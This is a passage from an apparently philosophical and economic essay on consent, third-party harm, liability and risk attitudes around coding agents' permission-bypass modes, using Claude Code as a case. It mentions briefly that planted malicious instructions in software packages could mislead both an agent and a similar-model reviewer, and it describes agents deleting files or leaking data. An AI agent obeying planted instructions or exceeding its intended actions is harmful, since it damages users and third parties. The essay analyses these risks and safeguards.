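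Others take more extreme positions. Gutmann Koch (2024) wants the law to make doctors responsible for ensuring that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives. In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), Miller and Wertheimer propose replacing autonomous authorisation with fair transactions as the standard for consent to clinical research.

Both theories give a developer reason to check that a user understands a dangerous setting before enabling it. Millum and Bromwich discuss a man who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that would put a device in his brain. They think his consent may be valid but that enrolling him could still be wrong, because researchers also have a duty to help people decide well. This duty grows with the stakes and sometimes requires testing what people have understood. The theories still disagree about whether the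 developer has violated the rights of a user who gets through the dialog without understanding the setting.

### Odds that nobody knows

Perhaps nobody knows how often bypass mode ends in disaster, since many losses go unreported and the rate depends on the task and the machine. Millum and Bromwich's reasoning implies that a user can still give valid consent if the developer is open about what it doesn't know. Dougherty reaches a similar result by comparing two researchers who give patients radium enemas. One does it in 1900, before anyone has discovered the danger, and the other does it in 2000 without mentioning the danger. Only the patient in 2000 can complain that the researcher failed to disclose it.

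Consent is harder to judge when a developer could have found out the odds but never tried. Millum and Bromwich think a negligently ignorant researcher breaches a professional duty to keep up with her field, but doesn't invalidate the consent, because she can't control anyone's decision by withholding what she doesn't know. Dougherty thinks researchers must disclose whatever they could reasonably be expected to know, so her negligence could invalidate it. His view seems better suited to software companies, because under Millum and Bromwich's view a developer with reports from thousands of sessions could keep its users' consent valid by never counting how many ended in disaster.

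Sometimes a user can decide without knowing the exact odds. Suppose a developer can say only that disasters happen between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 sessions. The freelance programmer from the earlier example saves $2 a session, so she breaks even on average if a disaster costs her $2,000 at the worst odds ($2 × 1,000) or $200,000 at the best ($2 × 100,000). If a disaster would cost her $500, bypass mode saves her money on average anywhere in that range, while at $1 million it loses her money throughout. If the cost is between $2,000 and $200,000, she has to guess, and she can still consent as long as she knows she is guessing.

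### One acceptance for thousands of actions

Faden and Beauchamp accept that people can authorise broadly as well as narrowly. A patient may even authorise a doctor to make every later decision about treatment. In principle, then, a user's single acceptance of risk could cover thousands of commands run by an agent.

In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) argue that consent grants only the permission that both parties take it to grant, including what the context implies. A patient who lets a nurse draw blood for a test has not agreed to lose two pints. In a similar example from Dougherty, someone who agrees to a friend's surprise has not agreed to a punch.

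A programmer who turns on bypass mode to fix a login page agrees to edits, tests and perhaps some new software packages. She does not agree to lose her home folder, just as a surgical patient does not agree to a slip of the scalpel. But both may have accepted the risk of such a mistake, and that acceptance depends on how large they thought the risk was.

The risk can change whenever the software does, because a new model may be more cautious or take more initiative than the last one. Past records are therefore weak evidence about a new version. Even after observing 10,000 of its sessions without a disaster, a developer could not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a disaster rate of about 1 in 3,300, six times the rate in the programmer's example.

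### The bypass-mode dialog

Claude Code is a useful test case because Anthropic documents how the program obtains and stores the user's acceptance. Users must accept responsibility in a warning dialog for actions taken without permission checks, and the program exits if they decline. Once they accept, Claude Code saves the answer and never shows the dialog again. It also shows no dialog in non-interactive runs, where a script typically starts the agent.

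The dialog does little to establish that the user is competent. Faden and Beauchamp define competence as the ability to perform a particular task, which here is judging what an unsupervised agent could do to the user's machine. Having to enable the mode at launch may deter some novices, but others will copy the command from a forum. A better filter would be to ask users what a sample command would delete.

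The documentation discloses the risks fairly well. It warns that the mode "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions" and recommends auto mode as a safer alternative. But users don't learn how often things go wrong or how much they could lose. Adding loss figures to the dialog would fix this. An invented example might read: "In the last million sessions outside a sandbox, users reported 50 permanent file losses, each typically destroying two weeks' work." If Anthropic has no such figures, it could say so in the dialog.

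Understanding is harder to ensure. Millum and Bromwich observe that medical consent forms often look like terms and conditions, which suggests to patients that nobody expects them to read carefully. A request to accept responsibility may well have the same effect on programmers. Developers could check understanding by asking users what the agent will be able to access and when they last restored a file from a backup.

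Faden and Beauchamp consider one set of consent rules better than another if it produces more genuine authorisations, turns away fewer people who have genuinely authorised the act, and lets through fewer who haven't. Even an imperfect check of this kind could do well by that standard. Suppose it stopped 15 of the 20 users without backups in the earlier group of 100, and wrongly stopped 4 of the 80 with backups. The group would go from losing $20,000 a year to gaining $93,000.

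The saved acceptance can also become outdated. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, wrote that from version 2.1.78 bypass mode still prompted before writing to certain protected folders, including the one that holds a project's version history. According to Anthropic's current documentation, those writes now run without a prompt. If both accounts are accurate, the mode some people accepted now allows more than it did when they accepted it. Plan mode has a similar problem. In sessions where bypass mode is available, plan mode doesn't block edits before the user approves a plan, which few users would guess from its name.

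Asking users to consent again would fix this, but asking after every release would probably teach them to dismiss the dialog. Developers would only need to ask again when an update expands what the mode allows, or when they learn that the risk is materially higher than they had said.

The "responsibility" that the user accepts also has limits. Faden and Beauchamp say that a person who authorises an act takes on some or all of the responsibility for its consequences, provided the other party carries it out without negligence. Dougherty adapts a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which officials dig up hazardous waste and a pedestrian is hurt taking a shortcut through the site. The officials' defence that he chose to walk there depends on whether they had good reason to dig, took reasonable precautions and publicised the danger. By the same reasoning, clicking to accept a risk does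 not make the user responsible for a fault that the developer knew about and left unfixed. This reasoning does not settle whether a court would enforce the waiver.

In non-interactive runs, the person who wrote the script has at least typed the option that turns off the checks, but a colleague who runs it later may not know the option is there. Claude Code already refuses to start a background session in bypass mode until the user has accepted the dialog interactively. It also ignores a project's own settings file if that file turns on bypass mode, so a downloaded project can't bypass the user's acceptance. Requiring a saved acceptance for scripts that run outside a recognised sandbox would prevent most of the remaining cases in which someone runs a script without having accepted the risk. Inside a well-isolated container, where Anthropic tells people to run such scripts, Feinberg's standard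 would be low because little could be lost.

### When the safe option is tedious

Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance. Users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that frequent requests for manual approval prevent users from starting a large task and walking away. Someone who turns down both options may just want to save time.

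A user who refuses a sandbox because it is tedious can still be choosing voluntarily, since people can choose voluntarily between unattractive options. But Dougherty holds that anyone who receives consent must first take reasonable steps to put the other person in a good position to decide, and cannot rely on consent that results from failing to do so. A developer that could easily have made its sandbox convenient, and chose not to, therefore has weak grounds for treating the user's refusal as consent to the danger. This objection doesn't apply if the tedium is unavoidable.

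A user's choice of bypass mode is better evidence of consent when auto mode is also available. Anthropic reports that in its testing auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did, and it interrupts users far less. Suppose auto mode gave the freelance programmer $1,800 of her $2,000 yearly saving and prevented four-fifths of her 0.05 expected disasters a year. Bypass mode would then save her only $200 more a year and add 0.04 expected disasters, so it would be worthwhile on average only if a disaster cost her less than $5,000. If she knows this and still chooses bypass mode, the developer has much better evidence that she accepts the risk. Users whose organisation or model doesn't support auto mode still face the older, more tedious options.

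### Deadlines and employers

Feinberg thought that time pressure and fatigue can make a choice less voluntary, but that hardly any choice is free of all such influences. A jury given only a week can still reach a voluntary verdict, and a Friday deadline is usually no worse. Still, the dialog appears just when the user wants to get to work, and Claude Code saves a hurried answer indefinitely. If she could accept for one session only, she could meet the deadline and think again on Monday.

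Pressure from an employer can be more serious. Dougherty argues that coercion by a third party can invalidate consent even if the person receiving the consent can't prevent the coercion. He thinks it is hard to say whether this still holds when that person doesn't know about the threat, as a developer usually wouldn't. On a common account, a proposal is coercive if refusing it leaves someone worse off than a baseline, such as what others owe them. A manager who threatens to dismiss staff for waiting on approval prompts may well be coercing them, while one who offers a bonus for fast work probably isn't.

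Even an employee under no pressure can accept only the risks she has the authority to accept. Most of the files and passwords on a company laptop belong to her employer, so when she accepts a risk dialog, that cannot count as the company's consent unless the company has given her that authority. An administrator could give the company's consent by accepting the dialog for all company machines, but this would not give the consent of customers whose records are on the laptop.

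## Arguments from harm to people who did not choose the risk

The freelance programmer may fully understand bypass mode and accept the danger to her own files. But suppose her laptop also holds a client's customer database, and the agent publishes it. Her consent gives the customers no reason to accept that. Even Mill and Feinberg, who would leave her free to ruin herself, accept that others may intervene when she endangers someone else. It is hard to say how much danger justifies intervening, because almost everything people do puts others at some risk.

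### Why one person can't consent for another

A user's consent to an agent's risks does not cover risks to other people, just as a patient's consent to surgery does not allow the surgeon to cut the patient in the next bed.

Feinberg builds consent into his definition of harm. In the synopsis that opens *Harm to Self*, he counts something as a harm, for the purposes of criminal law, only if it sets back a person's interests and violates their rights. A setback the person consented to does not violate their rights. If the agent deletes the programmer's files after she has validly accepted that risk, she has lost something but nobody has wronged her. Her consent does not cover the customers whose addresses the agent leaks, because they never agreed to the risk.

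Third parties can consent to risk on their own behalf. A client might let a programmer use unsupervised agents in return for a lower fee. That consent would apply to the client's own losses, but not to those of the client's customers, who probably don't know that the programmer exists.

### Who else stands to lose

Clients are the obvious third parties, but users can forget where they have stored client data. A programmer might copy a few thousand real client records to reproduce a bug, fix the bug, and leave the copy in a test folder for two years. She may then sincerely say that the machine holds only her own work.

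An employer is also a third party if an employee picks a risky mode without its permission, but if the company's administrator picked the mode, the company is the user.

The people who receive an agent's messages are easy to overlook. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention emails that harm their recipients by being inaccurate or abusive. A small firm might also pay an invoice that the agent sent to the wrong address. The user can't undo a sent message by restoring a backup, as they could with a deleted file.

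Users of shared software are the people most removed from the decision to accept an agent's risk. Many programmers maintain free code libraries that other people's programs download automatically. If a maintainer's agent publishes a broken or tampered version, the maintainer may lose an afternoon of work, while thousands of users lose much more.

These arguments also affect the case of the security engineer whose choice soft paternalists would not override. If her machine holds a customer database, her tested backups no longer help much, because they cannot retrieve data the agent has leaked.

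### How much risk is too much

In his essay *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, Feinberg calls one version of Mill's principle virtually beyond controversy. This version holds that preventing harm to others, or an "unreasonable risk of harm" to them, is always a relevant reason for a criminal prohibition. Douglas Husak, in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995), warns that including risk could make the principle too broad. People who drop out of school may be more likely to commit crimes later, so a government could claim that dropping out endangers others. How much the principle allows a government to prohibit therefore depends on which risks count as unreasonable.

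In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg gives a test for when to interfere with conduct that puts others at risk. The graver the possible harm, the less probable it has to be to justify interference. Feinberg weighs the size of the risk, which combines gravity and probability, against the value of the conduct to the person who wants to engage in it and to everyone else. For example, an ambulance driver may reasonably take a corner at a speed that would be unreasonable for someone late for lunch.

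The value to weigh against the risk is the difference between working with bypass mode and working without it, which is $2 a session in the running example. It is easy to count the value of the whole task instead. A hospital may badly need a programmer to fix its booking system, but it doesn't need her to do it without safety checks. The importance of the work may even be a reason against using the mode, since an agent can do more damage inside a hospital's systems than on a hobbyist's website.

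Any such test also has to account for changing facts. Husak points out that if 55 miles an hour is a reasonable speed on the New Jersey Turnpike and 60 is not, the difference depends on a fine balance of costs and benefits, which safer cars would change. A limit on agents that made sense for last year's model could therefore be unreasonable for this year's. A developer that withholds a setting punishes nobody, so it can presumably act on a smaller risk to others than Feinberg would require for a criminal law.

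### Paying for harm instead of forbidding it

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks why people shouldn't be free to violate each other's boundaries as long as they pay full compensation. Part of his answer is that people would fear some violations even if they knew they would be compensated. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour was lucky. But if a man tells her that he may break her arm next month and will pay her $2,000 if he does, she will spend the month jumping at noises. She would be much less anxious if he said he might take her car and compensate her for the inconvenience.

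Nozick adds that people can dread humiliation or disgrace even when they know they will be compensated. A leak of medical records seems closer to the broken arm in this respect, and a cancelled computing job closer to the borrowed car. His second objection is that paying people afterwards just enough to cover their loss is unfair, because the person who took the risk keeps the whole gain, whereas a client who negotiates beforehand can ask for a share of it.

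Hardly anyone would worry about a 1 in 20,000 danger, but Nozick observes that many such acts can together pose a real threat. He thinks banning all of them would be needlessly strict, so somebody has to decide which to allow, and he sees nobody in a position to do that in a society without a government. A developer can play something like that role for its own agent, since it can estimate the combined risk from all its users, which no single user has any reason to do.

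Nozick considers three ways society could treat a risky act: forbid it even when no harm results, allow it if the risk-taker compensates anyone she harms, or allow it if she compensates everyone she exposes to the risk, harmed or not. He thinks the third would be fairer than letting everyone impose normal risks on each other for free, but enormously cumbersome. If the database lists 500,000 customers and a leak would cost each of them 20 cents ($100,000 in all), a 1 in 20,000 chance of a leak per session means the programmer would owe each customer a thousandth of a cent per session.

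Requiring risk-takers to compensate only the people they harm is simpler, but some could never afford it. Nozick asks why some people should bear the burden of others' freedom, but notes that banning a risky activity also restrains many people who would never have hurt anyone, such as a driver with epilepsy who might go a lifetime without an accident. He concludes that those who gain safety from a ban must compensate anyone it leaves worse off than is normal in their society. The driver would be owed compensation because almost everyone drives, but a manufacturer who lost only his most profitable process would not be if he could still earn a living with a safer one.

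A programmer who can still use auto mode or a container is like the manufacturer, so on Nozick's principle nobody owes her compensation for losing bypass mode. But if the developer withdrew the only mode that works with her equipment, the principle would support compensating her, perhaps with a free hosted sandbox.

### The risks of ordinary life

If people had a strict right not to face risks they hadn't accepted, manual mode would violate it too, since a tired user can approve a disastrous command. Employing a human programmer would also violate it, since a programmer can lose a laptop. Barbara Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, makes this objection to philosophers who want rules about harm that do not add up gains and losses across different people. She argues that some of their rules do add them up, under another name, and that the others work only for unusual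 cases and "would rule out all action" if extended to ordinary risky conduct.

Sven Ove Hansson agrees that a strict right not to be exposed to risk by others is unworkable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), he points out that every resident of a town could veto everyone else's driving, which would end in stalemate. He still maintains that each person has a prima facie right of this kind, meaning one that holds unless something defeats it, and he then asks what can defeat it.

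Part of Hansson's answer is reciprocity. A exposes B to the danger of A's driving, and in exchange B may expose A to the danger of B's. The exchange can also involve different risks and benefits. Hansson holds that people may expose someone to a risk if doing so is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that also benefits her. The lawyer Charles Fried similarly proposes that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, but Nozick raises the awkward case of a child killed by a car before ever getting to drive.

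Customers in a leaked database may be in the child's position. Some of them run agents with the same settings and expose other people to similar risks, but others have never used an agent. Those others may still benefit if agents make the client's service cheaper or better. However, the programmer may keep the $2, and someone would have to show that bypass mode improves the service or lowers its price in a way that agents with ordinary safety checks would not.

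Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, tries to defend a right against risk by rethinking what risk is. The risk of an action can be understood as how probable harm is, or as how abnormal the circumstances would have to be for harm to occur. A careful driver usually hits someone only in unusual circumstances, whereas an agent can read "clean up old branches" too broadly in ordinary ones, even if the result is rarely serious. This may be why a 1 in 20,000 chance of harm from an agent seems worse than the same chance from a careful driver. The distinction is harder to apply when a model is so new that nobody knows what behaviour is normal for it.

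### What the programmer counts and what she leaves out

Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the one who chooses an externality. Let B be the yearly benefit of a setting and p the yearly chance of a disaster. A user who cares only about her own average result accepts the setting if

B > p × (her own loss).

For everyone together, the setting is worthwhile on average only if

B > p × (her own loss + everyone else's loss).

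The programmer saves $2,000 a year, and her yearly chance of a disaster is about 4.9%. Suppose a disaster would cost her $20,000 and others $100,000. Counting at most one disaster a year, she can expect to lose about $975, so she accepts the risk and comes out $1,025 ahead on average. But other people can expect to lose about $4,875, which leaves the whole group about $3,850 a year worse off. She may have understood the odds exactly and weighed her own interests sensibly. A clearer warning would not change her decision unless she also cared about the other people's losses.

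Better backups can worsen the conflict between a user's interests and other people's. In the last section's comparison, auto mode gave the user $1,800 of the $2,000 benefit and prevented four-fifths of the disasters. If a disaster would cost her $20,000, she does better in auto mode even if she ignores other people's losses. If good backups cut her own loss to $3,000, bypass mode leaves her about $84 a year better off but adds nearly $3,900 a year to other people's expected losses. A developer therefore can't rely on self-interest to keep users in the safer mode when they have little of their own to lose.

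Satisfying the second inequality is not enough to make a choice moral, however. If bypass mode saved her $7,000 a year, it would pass, since that exceeds $5,850, but the customers would still bear $4,875 of expected loss and get nothing in return. Hansson's condition would rule this out unless they received some of the gain. Nozick takes a similar view of pollution. If passengers gain more from noisy flights than the airport's neighbours lose, he would let the flights continue, but those who benefit should compensate the neighbours for soundproofing and the lost value of their homes.

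### When every copy fails together

So far, the programmer's disasters have been treated as independent of other users'. In practice, a very large number of users may run the same model, and every copy has the same faults. A model update can change, at the same time, how every agent interprets an ambiguous instruction. An attacker who plants a malicious instruction in a popular software package needs to find only one wording that works on that model.

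If 10,000 users have the programmer's odds and their disasters are independent, about 490 of them will have one in a typical year, and the number will nearly always fall between 420 and 560. At $120,000 each, the losses come to about $59 million a year. If all the danger instead comes from one shared flaw, with a 4.9% chance each year of hitting everyone, the average annual loss is the same, but the users lose $1.2 billion all at once, perhaps after fifteen years with no losses.

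None of the 10,000 could tell the difference from her own experience, because her odds are the same in both cases. But the difference matters a great deal to anyone who has to clean up. Experts who can help 490 firms over a year would be overwhelmed by 10,000 in one weekend, and a fund that collects $59 million a year can't pay out $1.2 billion in its second year. Hansson also notes that some people think it reasonable to take disproportionate care to avoid large disasters. Maximising expected value does not allow for that if every loss counts equally. Anyone who shares this caution has a reason to limit a shared danger more strictly than 10,000 separate ones.

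Safeguards can fail together. Hansson gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is higher than 1 in a billion, because the same fire could destroy them all. If an automated reviewer is built on a model much like the agent's, an instruction that misleads the agent may well mislead the reviewer. A sandbox does not interpret instructions, so it can't fail in that way, although it can have bugs.

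Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that a few companies' models may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. They also note that large numbers of fast, often correlated automated systems have already had effects that nobody predicted, such as sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading. Only the developer, or perhaps a regulator, can watch for this kind of danger, so the developer has a reason to set limits that no individual user's consent can remove.

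An override applied to every user is itself a shared component. If all users depend on one compulsory reviewer and an update breaks it, they all lose their protection at once, whereas users with a mix of sandboxes, prompts and reviewers would lose only some of it. Shared dangers are therefore a better reason to require some outer boundary than to require the same one for everyone.

### Bargaining, suing, insuring

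An override is only one way to make users take other people's losses into account. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase argued that preventing this kind of harm also imposes a loss on the person causing it. Cattle that stray onto a neighbour's land destroy crops, but fencing them in costs the rancher money. If the two can bargain freely, they will reach whatever arrangement is worth most to them jointly, regardless of who starts with the legal right.

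Suppose the client had to compensate the customers for all their losses. If the programmer has a right to use bypass mode, the client would pay her more than the roughly $1,025 she nets from it to stop, since the mode costs the client $4,875. If the client has a right to forbid it, she would not earn enough from it to buy permission. Either way, the safety checks stay on without the developer intervening. But Coase stressed that bargaining usually costs something, and half a million customers cannot negotiate with a freelancer they have never heard of. A developer has most reason to leave the user's choice alone when the people at risk are few, know about the agent and have a contract with the user.

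People who can't bargain beforehand may be able to sue afterwards. If the programmer had to pay for all the harm she caused, she would face the full $5,850 and decline to use bypass mode. A colleague who saves $10,000 a year by using it would keep it and pay for any damage. Liability has an advantage over an override because the developer does not know how much either of them gains.

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to be careful, so the threat of a lawsuit may not be enough. If a court could take only $15,000 from the programmer, her expected cost would be 4.9% of $35,000, or about $1,700, and she would still choose bypass mode. She would turn it down only if a court could take more than about $21,000.

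Victims may also never sue. Nozick describes a polluter who costs every person in the United States 20 cents. The total is huge, but no one would sue over 20 cents. The customers in the database also have too little at stake individually, and many would never learn which company had leaked their addresses. Nozick suggests letting lawyers sue on behalf of everyone affected. That helps with small claims, but not with a defendant who has no money.

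Compulsory insurance deals with the problem of a user who can't pay for the harm she causes. An insurer that knew the programmer's odds would charge her about $4,875 a year for bypass mode, before its own costs, and about $1,000 for auto mode. She would choose auto mode and still gain roughly $600 a year. That is better than an override that sent her back to approving every command, and it leaves her free to choose any mode as long as she is insured. But the insurer has to know which mode she uses, because she has no reason to switch if everyone is charged the same premium. An insurer would also struggle to set a premium for a model with no track record, and might refuse to cover a flaw that could affect all its customers at once.

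A developer could charge users for the risk they impose on others. In the running example, the expected harm to others is $5 a session ($100,000 ÷ 20,000), so a $5 surcharge would deter the programmer, who saves $2, but not someone who saves $12. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, by Toby Handfield and Trevor Pisciotta, defends the philosopher David McCarthy's related idea that people should be liable for imposing a risk of harm on others. The money would have to go into a fund for victims, because if the developer kept it, the customers would remain uncompensated and the developer would profit from the danger. The surcharge would also overcharge everyone who runs bypass mode in a sealed virtual machine, unless the developer could detect that.

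In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argues that, to reduce the combined cost of accidents and precautions, the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When any competent reviewer could recognise a command as dangerous, that party is probably the developer, which can write one check for all its users. The user is better placed to know that a test folder contains real names. The client may avoid an accident even more cheaply if it can replace the names with invented ones before handing the data over.

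Liability may lead a developer to override users' choices. If courts made the developer pay whenever its agent published a database, it would have its own reason to block the upload, and also a reason not to block uploads when doing so would burden users more than the risk justifies. A developer that bears neither the losses from leaks nor the burden of its users' lost time has less reason to weigh the two correctly.

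### Where an override helps and where it forbids too much

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared lawsuits with rules that bind people in advance. Rules work better when the people who cause harm can't pay for it or are unlikely to be sued. Lawsuits work better when those people know more than the rule-maker about the risks and benefits. An override is also a rule that binds people in advance, although a company sets it.

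The argument for an override is strongest for data like the customer database on a freelancer's laptop. The victims are too scattered to bargain or sue, the freelancer could not pay them, and the developer probably knows more than she does about how often its agent leaks data. Blocking only the dangerous actions would be the least intrusive choice. If false alarms from such a block cost her $100 a year, it would have to cut total losses by a little over two-thirds, from $5,850 to below $1,900, to be better than withdrawing bypass mode. If the software can't recognise enough of the dangerous actions to do that, withdrawing the mode from that laptop is the better choice on these figures.

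These arguments don't support withdrawing bypass mode from everyone. A user who runs the agent in an isolated machine, with no one else's data and no way to send messages, gains $2,000 and endangers practically nobody. Each exposed user causes a combined net loss of $3,850. If the developer had to either allow bypass mode for everyone or refuse it to everyone, refusing would save money overall only if more than about a third of users were exposed. But a developer that can detect isolation can require it for bypass mode, so that users who isolate their agents can still use the mode.

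A blanket override also forbids too much when a company is solvent and insured and its clients have agreed to the risk. The losses already fall on the company that chose the risk, and the developer would be substituting its guess for the decision of people who know their business better. Husak quotes the lawyer John Coffee, who thinks the law ought to "price, rather than to prohibit" conduct in which society sees some value. Working faster has some value, so a ban is the better policy only when the danger is hard to price.

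Overrides can also fail because users leave. Unlike a law, which binds every developer in its territory, a company's own limit binds only its customers. If half of the exposed users moved to a rival agent that was twice as dangerous, third parties would face the same total risk as before, and the users who stayed would have lost time without reducing it.

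## Telling a taste for risk from a mistake about it

Suppose again that the freelance programmer's agent can harm only her. She may turn on bypass mode because she knows the odds and likes the gamble, or because she misjudges them. A soft paternalist has a clear reason to step in only if she is mistaken, because a factual error makes her choice less voluntary and correcting it helps her get what she already wants. A taste for risk is part of what she wants, so overruling it for her own good would be hard paternalism.

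A user who likes risk and a user who misjudges it can make the same choice. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, helps distinguish them because it treats beliefs about the odds and attitudes to risk as separate quantities.

### Expected utility and its rival

The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains, a utility is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome. She multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. With only two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, this comes to:

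expected utility = worse value + p × (better value − worse value)

In other words, she is sure of at least the worse value and has a chance p of the improvement.

If utility measures only value, two people who agree on the values and the odds should make the same choice. The philosopher Johanna Thoma questions this in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) with an example of two medical treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by eighteen years, or 1.8 years on average. A patient who values every year equally would maximise expected utility by choosing the second treatment, but it seems just as rational to choose the first and rule out losing eighteen years.

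Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, allows for both choices by adding a risk function, r, which says how much weight a person gives to a chance of doing better:

risk-weighted expected utility = worse value + r(p) × (better value − worse value)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an 80% chance of the improvement counts for only 0.64, so the person leans towards caution. If r(p) is the square root of p, the same chance counts for 0.89, and she leans towards risk. Buchak mainly requires that an impossible benefit counts for nothing, that a certain one counts in full, and that a higher chance never counts for less than a lower one.

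If risk neutrality were the only rational attitude, a user who knowingly took a gamble that loses on average would be reasoning badly, and a soft paternalist might treat her taste for risk as a mistake that justifies an override. One argument for neutrality is that people who maximise expected utility do better in the long run, though according to the encyclopedia such arguments have lost some favour. Better long-run results also don't help a freelancer who goes bankrupt in her third year. Buchak argues that averaging is just one way to combine possible outcomes and that nothing makes it the only rational one. Some defenders of expected utility also accept that gambling can be rational, by letting the utility numbers reflect attitudes to risk as well as values.

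### A year in bypass mode

Suppose a disaster would cost the programmer $100,000. She ends the year $2,000 ahead if there is no disaster and $98,000 behind if there is one. With a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster per session, her chance of one over a year is about 4.9%. If we count at most one disaster a year and treat dollars as utilities, her expected result is $2,000 − 0.0488 × $100,000, or about minus $2,880.

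Let r(p) = p^k, where a k above 1 means caution and a k below 1 means a taste for risk. Bypass mode is then worth −$98,000 + 0.951^k × $100,000 to her. Refusing it is worth $0, so she accepts only if 0.951^k is more than 0.98, which requires a k below about 0.40. That is a stronger taste for risk than in Buchak's example of a risk-inclined person, who uses the square root (k = 0.5) and would still refuse bypass mode. If the same k governs her other choices, a programmer who accepts would also pay more than $750 for a coin toss that pays $1,000 or nothing.

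A second programmer believes that the danger is ten times rarer. She expects to lose about $500 a year and come out $1,500 ahead, so she accepts without any taste for risk. In fact she would accept even if she were very cautious:

| Danger she believes in, per session | Yearly chance | Average result she expects | She accepts if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 4.9% | −$2,880 | 0.40 |
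| 1 in 50,000 | 2.0% | about $0 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.5% | +$1,500 | 4.0 |

A cautious person who has the odds wrong can therefore end up with a setting that would suit only a keen gambler.

Mistakes are probably the more common explanation when the stakes are this high. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite lottery experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 6% to 15% of participants sought risk, while 56% to 81% avoided it. Few of the risk-seekers are likely to have had a k below 0.40. But a developer should first rule out the possibility that the user has less to lose. If a disaster would cost her less than about $41,000, bypass mode pays off on average, so she could choose it without having a taste for risk or making a mistake.

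A mistake also matters only if correcting it would change the choice. A programmer with a k of 0.3 who believes the odds are 1 in 200,000 is wrong about the danger, but she would accept the true odds too. The simplest way to find out is to show users the real figure and see who changes their mind. Those who persist may like the gamble, or they may think the figure doesn't apply to them. Asking them for their own estimate would help tell these two reasons apart.

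### How a negligible risk adds up

Users can misjudge the odds by considering only a single session. Over n independent sessions, each with a chance q of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 1 in 20,000, that chance is 0.1% for a week of 20 sessions, 4.9% for the programmer's full year, and 50% after nearly fourteen years.

Repetition makes some gambles safer. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would sensibly refuse one such toss but accept a hundred, since each is worth $125 on average and the chance of being behind after a hundred is only about 7%. In the bypass mode example, however, more sessions mean a larger expected loss, because each session saves $2 but carries an expected loss of $5.

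Some philosophers hold that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Even if the programmer ignores the danger on this principle, her choice is hard to regard as a considered taste rather than a mistake, because it depends on how the software divides up the question. Suppose she ignores any danger rarer than 1 in 1,000. She would accept a thousand sessions one at a time, yet refuse the same thousand offered as a package. Since Claude Code saves a user's acceptance of bypass mode indefinitely, a yearly figure describes what she is accepting better than a figure for one session.

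### What a million sessions show

Her own experience will do little to correct the mistake. Suppose she first thinks the odds of a disaster are equally likely to be 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 200,000. A year without a disaster has a 95% chance at the first rate and a 99.5% chance at the second, so it should raise her confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to 51%. Ten safe years should raise it to 61%.

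A developer with records of a million sessions would expect about 50 disasters at the higher rate and 5 at the lower, so it could easily tell the two rates apart. If it counted 50, the 95% margin of error would put the true rate between about 1 in 27,000 and 1 in 15,000. It would also learn which kinds of task had gone wrong, whereas most users would never see a disaster.

The developer's figure is still an average. If half of those million sessions ran in sealed containers where no disaster was possible, the rate for the other sessions would be 1 in 10,000, and the programmer's yearly chance of a disaster would be 9.5%. If the developer quoted her the overall figure, she would still be wrong about her risk, though by less than before.

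This advantage brings duties. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers owe users a duty of care, meaning that they must take reasonable precautions against harm they can foresee. In their example, a driver who never had his brakes checked is negligent, and one who knows they are bad is reckless. Likewise, a developer that doesn't test its agent's behaviour is negligent, and one that knows of a danger and takes too few precautions is reckless. They also want developers to publish track records, as American retirement plans must publish each fund's returns over one, five and ten years. For coding agents, the equivalent might be the number of serious losses per 100,000 sessions, listed by permission mode and by whether the agent ran in a sandbox.

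Users can be reckless or negligent too. People usually judge a driver who knowingly endangers others more harshly than one who failed to notice the danger. But a user who knowingly risks harm only to herself has a stronger claim to be left alone than one who never checked the risk.

### Representatives and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to build an agent. A proxy agent represents its user and copies her attitude to risk, so a gambler's agent would also take gambles. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or tightly limits that attitude, and users choose from a menu. Permission modes already resemble such a menu, although they constrain the agent from outside rather than setting its attitude to risk.

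Which model is better depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly bets a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. She has lost nothing she valued if caution was only her strategy for getting money, but if she minds the gamble itself, he has harmed her even though she is richer. A user who minds risk itself therefore has a stronger complaint when a developer sets her agent's risk attitude for her, and so does a user who likes risk for its own sake.

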